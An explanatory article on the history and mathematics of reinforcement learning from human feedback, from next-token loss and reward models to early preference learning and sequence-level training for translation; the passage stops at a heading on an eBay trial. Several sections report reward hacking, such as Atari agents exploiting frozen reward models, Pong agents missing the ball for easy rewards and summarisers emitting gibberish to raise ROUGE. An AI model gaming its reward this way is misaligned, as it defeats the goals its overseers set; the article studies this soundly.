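# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it became the standard way to align language models, and why researchers tried to drop the reinforcement learning

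## Language models, rewards and human preferences: the basics

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People are shown pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any output. The first model then trains by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to produce outputs that score well. The method became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and said that RLHF was part of its training. RLHF also works on game-playing programs and simulated robots, but it is mainly used on language models. The argument for using it on them starts from the difference between what they first learn to do and what people want from them.

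### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, the units into which software cuts a text. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which can be one token but more often splits into "learn" and "-ing". From the tokens so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (The vocabulary of Llama 3, a model from Meta, has 128,000 entries.) The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

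$$p_\theta(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining, the first and largest round of training, adjusts these parameters to maximise the likelihood of a huge collection of existing text, which means making that text as probable as possible under the model.

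Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains likelihood with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. A fair coin produces that result with a probability of about 0.001. A coin that lands heads 85% of the time produces it with a probability of about 0.24, and no other bias does better, so 85% is the maximum-likelihood estimate. A language model is the same exercise with billions of parameters in place of one and, for Llama 3, more than 15 trillion tokens in place of 20 tosses. Since a product of so many small numbers is awkward to handle, training minimises the negative logarithm instead, which turns the product into a sum:

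$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token adds a term to this loss. The term is close to zero if the model gave the actual token a probability near 1, and large if the probability was near 0.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pretraining, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that has had further training, including on preferences, answers in two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of his two terms. The base model also gave the right name, but surrounded it with plausible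 web text because predicting such text is what lowers the loss in pretraining.

### Why likelihood is a poor stand-in for quality

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. An obvious fix is to collect good answers and continue training the model on them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT helps a lot, turning a model that completes text into one that answers questions.

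But the loss stays the same, and some of its faults have little to do with web pages. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that maximum likelihood does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. Suppose the human-written summary reads "The court fined the company in March". If the model gives "fined" a probability of 20% and puts the rest on "penalised", the loss at that word is $-\log 0.2$, about 1.6. The loss at "March" is the same if the model gives it 20% and puts the rest on "May". But the model will usually write "penalised" in the first case, which leaves the summary accurate, and "May" in the second, which makes it false.

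The same paper lists two further faults. The first is that, to get a low loss, a model has to spread its probability over all the human examples, including the bad ones. Filtering the examples eases this, but somebody must judge their quality, and "March" and "fined" still have equal weight afterward. The second is a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model predicts each token from a passage that a person wrote, but in use it continues from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes, and so drifts into passages unlike any it trained on.

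*The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) objects that the training signal applies to one token at a time, whereas almost every test of a language model evaluates the entire output.

Fitting the training text more closely apparently improves factual accuracy only up to a point. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that predicting text and generating it have different requirements, and that a model which predicts well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but is useless as a description of how people write, while models that fit the distribution of real text make errors because they fit it. Both arguments give reason to doubt that a low enough next-token loss would be sufficient for accuracy, though neither makes a case for reinforcement learning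 in particular.

### Rewards for whole outputs

The alternative is to score the finished output and train on the score. Reinforcement learning provides the methods for this, and its central concept is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. It switches the heater at random at first, then over many attempts settles on a rule that earns more points.

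For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text it has produced so far, and the action is the next token, so the policy is the language model itself. The task is simpler than the thermostat's because an answer does not change which prompt comes next, but harder because the reward may come only at the end. The thermostat can earn a point at every step, while Stiennon and colleagues gave their summariser one reward for the entire summary. A reward that applies to a whole output is called sequence-level.

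Next-token training can compute directly how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. A score for a finished text offers no such route, because the model arrived at the text by drawing tokens at random, and the score may come from a person or a program with no derivative at all. Policy gradient methods get round this with the following formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

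- $J(\theta)$ is the average reward that the policy earns.
- $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that a quantity rises fastest.
- $x$ is a prompt from a dataset $D$.
- $y$ is an output that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ has just produced for that prompt.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such prompts and outputs.
- $R(x,y)$ is the reward for the whole output.
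- $b(x)$ is the baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt.
- $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the output.

In practice, the algorithm samples some outputs, scores them, and makes those that beat the baseline more probable and the others less. The reward only multiplies the gradient of each output's log probability, so the reward itself needs no derivative. This works because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of an average can therefore be rewritten as an average of gradients, which sampling can estimate.

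Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes gradient estimates less noisy without changing the expected gradient. Suppose the policy writes two summaries that score 7 and 9. Without a baseline, the update pushes both up, the second slightly harder. With a baseline of 8, the weights are −1 and +1, and the update pushes the weaker summary down. The expected gradient stays the same because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the terms that the baseline multiplies average out to zero. Estimates from a handful of samples vary widely, and Lambert notes that even a crude baseline, such as the average reward in the batch, steadies them substantially. A more elaborate choice is a separate value network that predicts the reward from a partial output. The basic method is called REINFORCE.

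The log-probability of an output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and without a value network the update still weights every token equally. If a good summary contains one wrong date, the update makes that date more probable along with everything else, and undoing this takes many more samples. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy gradient algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, adds a limit on how far each update can move the policy.

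### Turning comparisons into scores

All of this requires a reward, and nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, although people can recognise one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that it is often much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. In their example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. The resulting record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but no numerical score.

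The Bradley–Terry model supplies the numbers. It assumes that each output has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap $g$ between their scores:

$$g = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two outputs score 1.0 and 0.0, the model implies a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. A gap of 2 implies 88%, and equal scores imply an even split. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each output's true score plus a random error, then picks the output that seems to score higher. If the errors are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

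To fit the scores, training maximises likelihood once more, this time the likelihood of people's choices. With $y_w$ for the output that the person preferred, $y_l$ for the other, and $\phi$ for the parameters of the reward model, the loss on one comparison is

$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

With the earlier scores of 1.0 and 0.0, the loss is about 0.31 if the person preferred the first output and about 1.31 if they preferred the second. In the second case, the update narrows the gap between the scores or reverses it. This method is closely related to logistic regression, and Liu and colleagues show that the two are identical when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. Engineers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which gives next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number.

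Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 101 and 100 imply the same 73% chance that the first answer is preferred as scores of 1 and 0. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. To set a reference point, Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. The ambiguity does little harm to the policy gradient, because adding a constant to every reward on a prompt has the same effect as changing the baseline, which leaves the expected update unchanged.

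The assumption of a single hidden score is a bigger concession. A 73% preference might mean that everybody slightly prefers the first output, or that 73% of people firmly prefer the first and 27% firmly prefer the second. The model assigns the same gap of 1.0 in both cases. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to another, and Bradley–Terry treats all of that as random error around one shared ranking. Lambert defends the model as a useful approximation that often works well.

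### Measuring how far a model has moved

Because the scores are approximate, RLHF usually deducts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of the model it started from, the reference model. That calls for a measure of distance between two models, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outputs, it is

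$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

For each output drawn from $P$, take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. The divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If $P$ splits 90 to 10 between two answers and $Q$ splits 50 to 50, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the distributions gives about 0.51, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

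In RLHF, $P$ is normally the policy and $Q$ the reference model, so the divergence is large when the policy favours outputs that the reference model would hardly ever produce. Researchers can't sum over every possible text, so they estimate the divergence by averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities on samples that the policy already generates during training. Zeng and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimising the divergence in the opposite order, with the human demonstrators as $P$ and the model as $Q$. This divergence is large when the model gives too little probability to something a demonstrator wrote, which is why fine-tuning copies the weak examples along with the good ones.

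### The three stages

Standard RLHF has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from example answers to a set of prompts by ordinary next-token prediction. In the second, people compare outputs from the fine-tuned model, and a reward model learns to score answers from their choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss. In the third, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model answers further prompts and the reward model scores the answers. PPO or another policy gradient algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable, while the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues note that the last two stages can be repeated with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers.

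## Learning a reward from human judgements in games and robotics, 2008–2018

Before applying RLHF to language models, researchers developed its last two stages on games and robots: learning a reward from people's judgements, and then training on it. In these tasks, people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not perform themselves.

### Training by approval

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had people train a Tetris program by watching it play and sending it positive or negative signals. The program described the board with 22 numbers, or features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. It described a move by how much the move changed each feature, and predicted the trainer's approval as a weighted sum of those changes:

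$$\hat{h} = \sum_{i=1}^{22} w_i \, \Delta f_i$$

Here $\Delta f_i$ is the change in feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. After each signal from the trainer, the program adjusted the weights to shrink the gap between predicted and actual approval. It then made the move with the highest predicted approval.

This is supervised learning with a very short horizon, since the program chose each move only to maximise the trainer's approval of that move. Knox and Stone reasoned that the program did not need to look further because the trainer was already thinking ahead. A trainer who sees a piece cover a hole disapproves at once, long before the hole leads to a loss.

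Nine people trained the TAMER program, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The closest autonomous learner in Knox and Stone's comparison needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. But the program then stopped improving, while the best autonomous methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach it any more. Knox and Stone suspected that the plateau came from the simple update rule, and perhaps the weighted sum, rather than from the trainers.

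Trainers also expect more as the program improves, so a move they praise in the first game may get no praise in the fourth. TAMER adjusted for this by giving recent feedback more weight. Asking trainers which of two behaviours is better avoids much of the problem, because the answer doesn't depend on how high their standards are that day.

### Early work with comparisons

Numerical rewards can also be arbitrary. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues cite an earlier study of cancer treatment that set the reward for a patient's death at −60. No medical fact determines that number, and it is hard to know how a different number would change the treatment without testing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead learned a ranking of the available actions in each situation from comparisons alone.

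One reason Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used comparisons in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) was that an expert may know what a swarm of robots should do together without knowing what reward each robot should get. In their method, the robot demonstrates a behaviour, the expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the program updates its estimate of the expert's preferences before choosing the next demonstration. They tested it on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

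In a follow-up, *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) tried to use fewer comparisons. Their program grouped sensor and motor readings into clusters, measured the share of time each trajectory (the full record of one attempt at the task) spent in each cluster, and scored the trajectory by a weighted sum of those shares. To choose the next demonstration, the program estimated the score of the better of the new attempt and the current best, averaged over all the weightings that fitted the expert's answers so far. On two standard problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, it needed about 15 comparisons to match a rival method that started from an expert's demonstration.

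However, each comparison covered a whole trajectory, and one attempt with the car could last 1,000 steps. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used short snippets instead, typically 10 steps long. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the snippet closer to what that policy would have done. Both snippets had to begin in the same state, so the method needed a simulator that could start from any chosen point. With the car, 50 questions picked for how much the answer would change the program's estimate of the target policy worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but on a bicycle-balancing task, careful selection barely helped.

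In all the experiments by Fürnkranz and Wilson, and in those in *APRIL*, a program stood in for the human judge. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) modelled human error by making mistakes more likely when two demonstrations are close in quality. In simulation, the user made more mistakes when the learning program was set to expect a less reliable user, because the program then learned more slowly and kept showing poor demonstrations that were hard to tell apart. The method also worked on a real humanoid robot, which needed about 10 comparisons to reach a target pose when the task had 13 states, and 24 when it had 20.

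### Christiano and colleagues: short clips and deep networks

These were small problems, and most of the systems relied on weighted sums of features that researchers usually picked by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used neural networks for both the policy and the reward, on simulated robots and on Atari games played from the screen image. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to judge in full. People therefore judged less than 1% of the experience of the agent (the program that acts), and a reward model scored the rest.

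Three processes ran at the same time, without waiting for each other:

1. The policy acted in the game or simulator, the reward model scored each step, and a policy gradient algorithm updated the policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. Software took pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person. The person chose the better clip, called it a tie, or said that the two were impossible to compare, in which case the software discarded the pair.
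3. Supervised learning fitted the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The loss was the Bradley–Terry loss, with the score of a clip equal to the sum of the rewards at its steps. For clips $c^1$ and $c^2$, with observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$:

$$\hat{R}(c) = \sum_{t \in c} \hat{r}(o_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{P}(c^1 \succ c^2) = \sigma\big(\hat{R}(c^1) - \hat{R}(c^2)\big)$$

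$$L(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{(c^1, c^2, \mu)} \Big[\mu_1 \log \hat{P}(c^1 \succ c^2) + \mu_2 \log \hat{P}(c^2 \succ c^1)\Big]$$

The label $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first clip, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. People judged only whole clips, but the model had to give the policy a reward at every step. It could learn which moments mattered because similar moments appeared in many clips, some preferred and some not.

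Christiano and colleagues made several changes to this basic design, including one to account for careless answers. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but people sometimes hit the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which replaces $\hat{P}$ with $0.9\hat{P} + 0.05$. Suppose one clip outscores the other by 10 and the person picks the worse one. The plain loss is about 10, enough for one slip to distort the reward model, while the adjusted loss is about 3.

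They also trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their outputs after putting them on a common scale. The ensemble also helped choose which pairs people would compare. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most. The researchers called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

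### How far the labels went

Most of the human judges were contractors, who got a one- or two-sentence description of the task and a short guide to good and bad behaviour. For Atari, the contractors first played the game for five minutes. Each comparison took them three to five seconds. The researchers hid the true reward from the agent during training, then used it to score the agent's behaviour. They also ran versions in which a program made each comparison according to the true reward.

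On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 simulated labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success. Human labels clearly beat simulated ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the contractors' instructions put standing upright first.

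However, training on learned rewards tended to be less stable and more variable, which average performance does not show. The results with human labels came from a single run per task, while those with simulated labels were averaged over five, and one of the researchers supplied the human labels for two of the eight tasks. "Nearly matched" is a fair description of the human results, but a single run is weak evidence of how often they would repeat.

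The seven Atari games were harder, and 5,500 human labels gave mixed results. With simulated labels, the method came close to true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong, did so more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never matched it on Breakout and Space Invaders. Agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the human-trained agent never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, a racing game, the human-trained agent outperformed the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the true reward, whereas the contractors gave credit for getting closer to overtaking.

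The method was mainly meant to teach behaviour that has no ready-made reward. Using 900 comparisons that they judged themselves in less than an hour, the researchers taught a one-legged simulated robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. With another 800 comparisons, they taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 to teach an agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

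Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of Atari training cost about $25 in rented computing, while 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns; halving it, for example, would have saved only $18.

### Why the labels had to keep coming

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, using simulated labels. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. With this change, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

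This happened because the agent's behaviour changed during training. Early clips show a nearly random player, so the reward model is trained on the situations such a player reaches. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no one has judged, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. The early labels had captured part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. When researchers later applied the method to text, they again had to decide whether to collect labels continuously or in large batches.

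Other tests supported the use of comparisons and clips. On the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained to predict each clip's true total reward, probably because those totals varied widely. On Atari, where the researchers had limited rewards to a narrow range, neither approach was consistently better. On the robotics tasks, the reward model also learned much less from each judgement when people compared single frames instead of clips. People needed a moment to work out what was happening in any clip, so the researchers looked for the shortest clip length at which this initial time no longer made up most of the time spent on a judgement.

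### Adding demonstrations, and exploiting the reward

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed two weaknesses of learning from comparisons. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing, and a person comparing clips supplies only a few hundred bits of information per hour. They first trained the policy to imitate an expert player, then continued training it with a learned reward. In some runs, they also generated labels automatically by pairing clips of the expert with early clips of the agent and marking the expert's as better.

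With around 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. The combination outplayed the human expert in Pong and Enduro, which imitation alone could not have done. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare and hard to find, the agent made no progress from comparisons without demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. The researchers dropped the ensemble because choosing clips by its members' disagreement worked no better than choosing at random and slowed the updates.

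To test the reward models directly, the researchers then froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse than training the agent and reward model together. The predicted reward climbed while the actual game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly. Part of the reason was that the models matched the true reward well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment.

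When labelling continued during training, such exploits didn't last. Once an agent began to use a loophole often, the annotator saw clips of it and gave labels that corrected the reward model. Scores still dipped for a while in some runs, especially when the labels were noisy. Most of these experiments used simulated labels that arrived after every round of training, whereas human labels arrived about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds.

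Human judgement caused problems that more of the same labels could not fix. Annotators made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. They also tried to help by rewarding steps towards the goal, as the Enduro contractors had done with better results. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and collecting an easy hit when play restarted.

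## Training text generators on scores for whole outputs, 2015–2019

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation already had scores for whole outputs, because they had long tested systems by automatically comparing each output with one a person had written. From 2015 they began to train systems on those scores, and they later arrived at RLHF by training on scores from people.

### Exposure bias and MIXER

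Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the term exposure bias for the mismatch between training on human-written text and continuing from the model's own words. An earlier remedy was to feed the model some of its own words during training while still training it to predict the next word of the reference text. In the paper's example of how this goes wrong, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" again.

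Researchers proposed having the model write its own outputs during training and rewarding them with the metrics they already used for testing. BLEU, the standard metric in translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases (up to four words) also occur in a reference translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE is its counterpart in summarisation. One version, ROUGE-2, measures the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also occur in the output.

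These metrics are crude. The reference "The court fined the company in March" contains six two-word sequences. "The court fined the company in May" matches five of them, so its ROUGE-2 score is 0.83, even though it is false. "The company was fined in March" is true but matches only two, so it scores 0.33.

Neither metric has a derivative, so Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE. Starting from a random model, it never got anywhere in a reasonable time. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a random model practically never writes anything that deserves a reward. Imitation narrows the search: one of their pretrained models was in effect choosing among about 50 words at each step. Their method, MIXER, therefore moves from imitation to reinforcement learning in steps:

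1. The model learns by next-word imitation alone.
2. For each training sentence, imitation continues on all but the last two or three words. The model writes those itself, and REINFORCE updates them according to the score of the whole sentence.
3. After a further period of training, the model takes over another two or three words. This repeats until it writes the entire sentence.

MIXER beat imitation on all three tasks tested. ROUGE-2 on news headlines rose from 13.0 to 16.2, BLEU on German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.2. But gains on one metric did not carry over to another. A headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 from imitation alone, while a model trained on BLEU scored 9.3. If training had simply made the headlines better, both metrics should have risen.

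### What human raters saw

Wu, Schuster and colleagues at Google tried the same idea on a much larger system in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They first trained their model by imitation until it stopped improving, then refined it with reinforcement learning. They replaced BLEU, which was designed for whole test sets and works poorly on single sentences, with a similar score. This score is either the share of the output that occurs in the reference or the share of the reference that occurs in the output, whichever is smaller. The baseline was the average score of 15 sampled translations of the same sentence. They kept a small amount of imitation loss in the objective to stabilize training.

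Reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU of eight English-to-French models from 38.95 to 39.92, but for English to German, average BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60. The team then combined the eight French models into one system and asked people fluent in both languages to rate its translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning had raised this system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. The team thought the sample might have been too small, the gain in BLEU too slight to notice, or BLEU a poor match for what readers value. They left reinforcement learning out of their tests on Google's production data.

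In summarisation, the gap between metric and reader was too wide to put down to a small sample. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on news articles with ROUGE-L, a version of the metric based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For each article, the model produced one summary by sampling and another by always taking its most probable next word. The second summary's score served as the baseline, so training made a sampled summary more probable only if it beat what the model would normally write. The researchers compared this with imitation and with a weighted sum of the two losses. Five people rated each of 100 summaries per method from 1 to 10:

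| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both losses together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone gave the highest scores on these two metrics but the least readable summaries. One summary, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, ended with "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and then single words. Its ROUGE-1 score, which counts single matching words, was 50, against 41.6 for the imitation model's summary. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

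Adding the imitation loss fixed the readability problem and kept part of the gain in ROUGE, probably because imitation keeps the model close to text that people write, while ROUGE doesn't measure whether a sentence is finished. Training was also hard to keep stable. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) called reinforcement learning effective for translation but difficult to use in practice for this reason, especially with deep models and large datasets.

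### Sequence Tutor and the KL penalty

The mixed loss still needs a human-written reference for every training example. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, found a way to stay close to human examples without one. They worked on melodies and on molecules written as strings of characters, where they could write down some rules for a good output but did not trust those rules to be complete. They kept a frozen copy of the pretrained model and charged the new model for moving away from it. With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen copy, $r(y)$ for the reward of the whole sequence and $c$ for a constant, training maximises

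$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Writing out the divergence token by token gives

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{r(y)}{c} + \sum_{t} \big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the sequence so far. The $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ term favours tokens that the original model considers likely. The $-\log \pi_\theta$ term favours keeping several options open, and without it the best policy would always choose the same token in the same situation. A larger $c$ gives the rules less weight and the original model more. The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while paying for each departure from a given policy. Jaques and colleagues did not use policy gradients,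 but trained networks to predict the value of each possible next token.

For the melodies, the researchers pretrained a model on 30,000 songs and took their rules from a textbook on composition. The rules included staying in key, repeating motifs and not playing the same note over and over. In the pretrained model's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated run, compared with almost none in melodies from the three versions of Sequence Tutor. The researchers also trained a model on the rules alone, with no link to the pretrained model. The frozen copy of the pretrained model gave this model's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as if they had been chosen at random from the 38 possible actions, so the model had kept nothing it learned from real songs in pretraining. The three versions with the link stayed closer to the pretrained model.

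Listeners who compared pairs of melodies clearly preferred all three versions to the pretrained model. But the test left out the model trained on the rules alone, so it does not measure how much the penalty added. One of the two favourite versions lacked the $-\log \pi_\theta$ term.

The molecule experiment showed that the penalty does not stop a model from exploiting a bad reward. The model scored well by repeatedly writing the single-atom molecule "N" or long chains of carbon, and the researchers had to add penalties for both. The final model produced valid molecules 36% of the time, up from 30%, but the molecules were simpler, and their score on a standard estimate of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

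*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2019) applied KL control to conversation. The rewards came from signs of approval in recorded conversations between people and chatbots. A KL penalty kept the model close to its pretrained version while it learned from this fixed dataset. That same year, OpenAI researchers used a KL penalty with a learned reward on a much larger language model.

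### Learning from one rating per output

ROUGE and BLEU need reference texts, and professional translations are expensive. Rating a translation is much quicker than writing one, and users of a translation service may do it for free. A rating of a single output is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, because a gambler who plays one slot machine doesn't learn what the others would have paid. In bandit structured prediction, the system produces one complex output for each input, such as a translation, and gets a score for it, but never sees a correct answer or a score for any alternative. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, calculated that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token translations of a sentence, and the system gets a score for only one of them.

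Sokolov, Kreutzer, Riezler and a colleague developed this approach for translation in *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* (2016). In the basic version, the system samples a translation, receives a score and updates itself in proportion to the score. In the pairwise-preference version, it samples two translations and is told only which is better, and the update makes it more likely to draw a pair in the preferred order. Each judgement updates the translation system directly, whereas Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model to their comparisons. In these early experiments, a program supplied the feedback.

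Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether learning would survive more realistic raters. They took sentence-level BLEU as the true quality of a translation, then distorted it in three ways before showing it to the system:

- **Coarseness.** They rounded the score to a few levels, as a star rating does. With six or more levels the system improved as much as it did with exact scores, and it still gained at least a point with only two.
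- **Noise.** They added random error that matched real ratings of 7,200 translations, in which one with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. This cut the improvement by about 30%.
- **Skew.** They made raters too harsh or too generous. This cost little except with extremely harsh raters, who reduced the gain on Chinese–English by 35%.

With undistorted scores, the gain was 2.8 points of sentence-level BLEU on German–English and 1.1 on Chinese–English. The system had already seen over 95% of the sentences in supervised training, so these figures mostly measure how well it corrected earlier mistakes. On new text, measured with BLEU over the whole test set, the gains were 1.8 and 0.9. The noise was also easier to learn from than real human errors, because it was random error around the correct score. A person who rates something other than the translation makes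 errors that do not average out.

### The eBay trial

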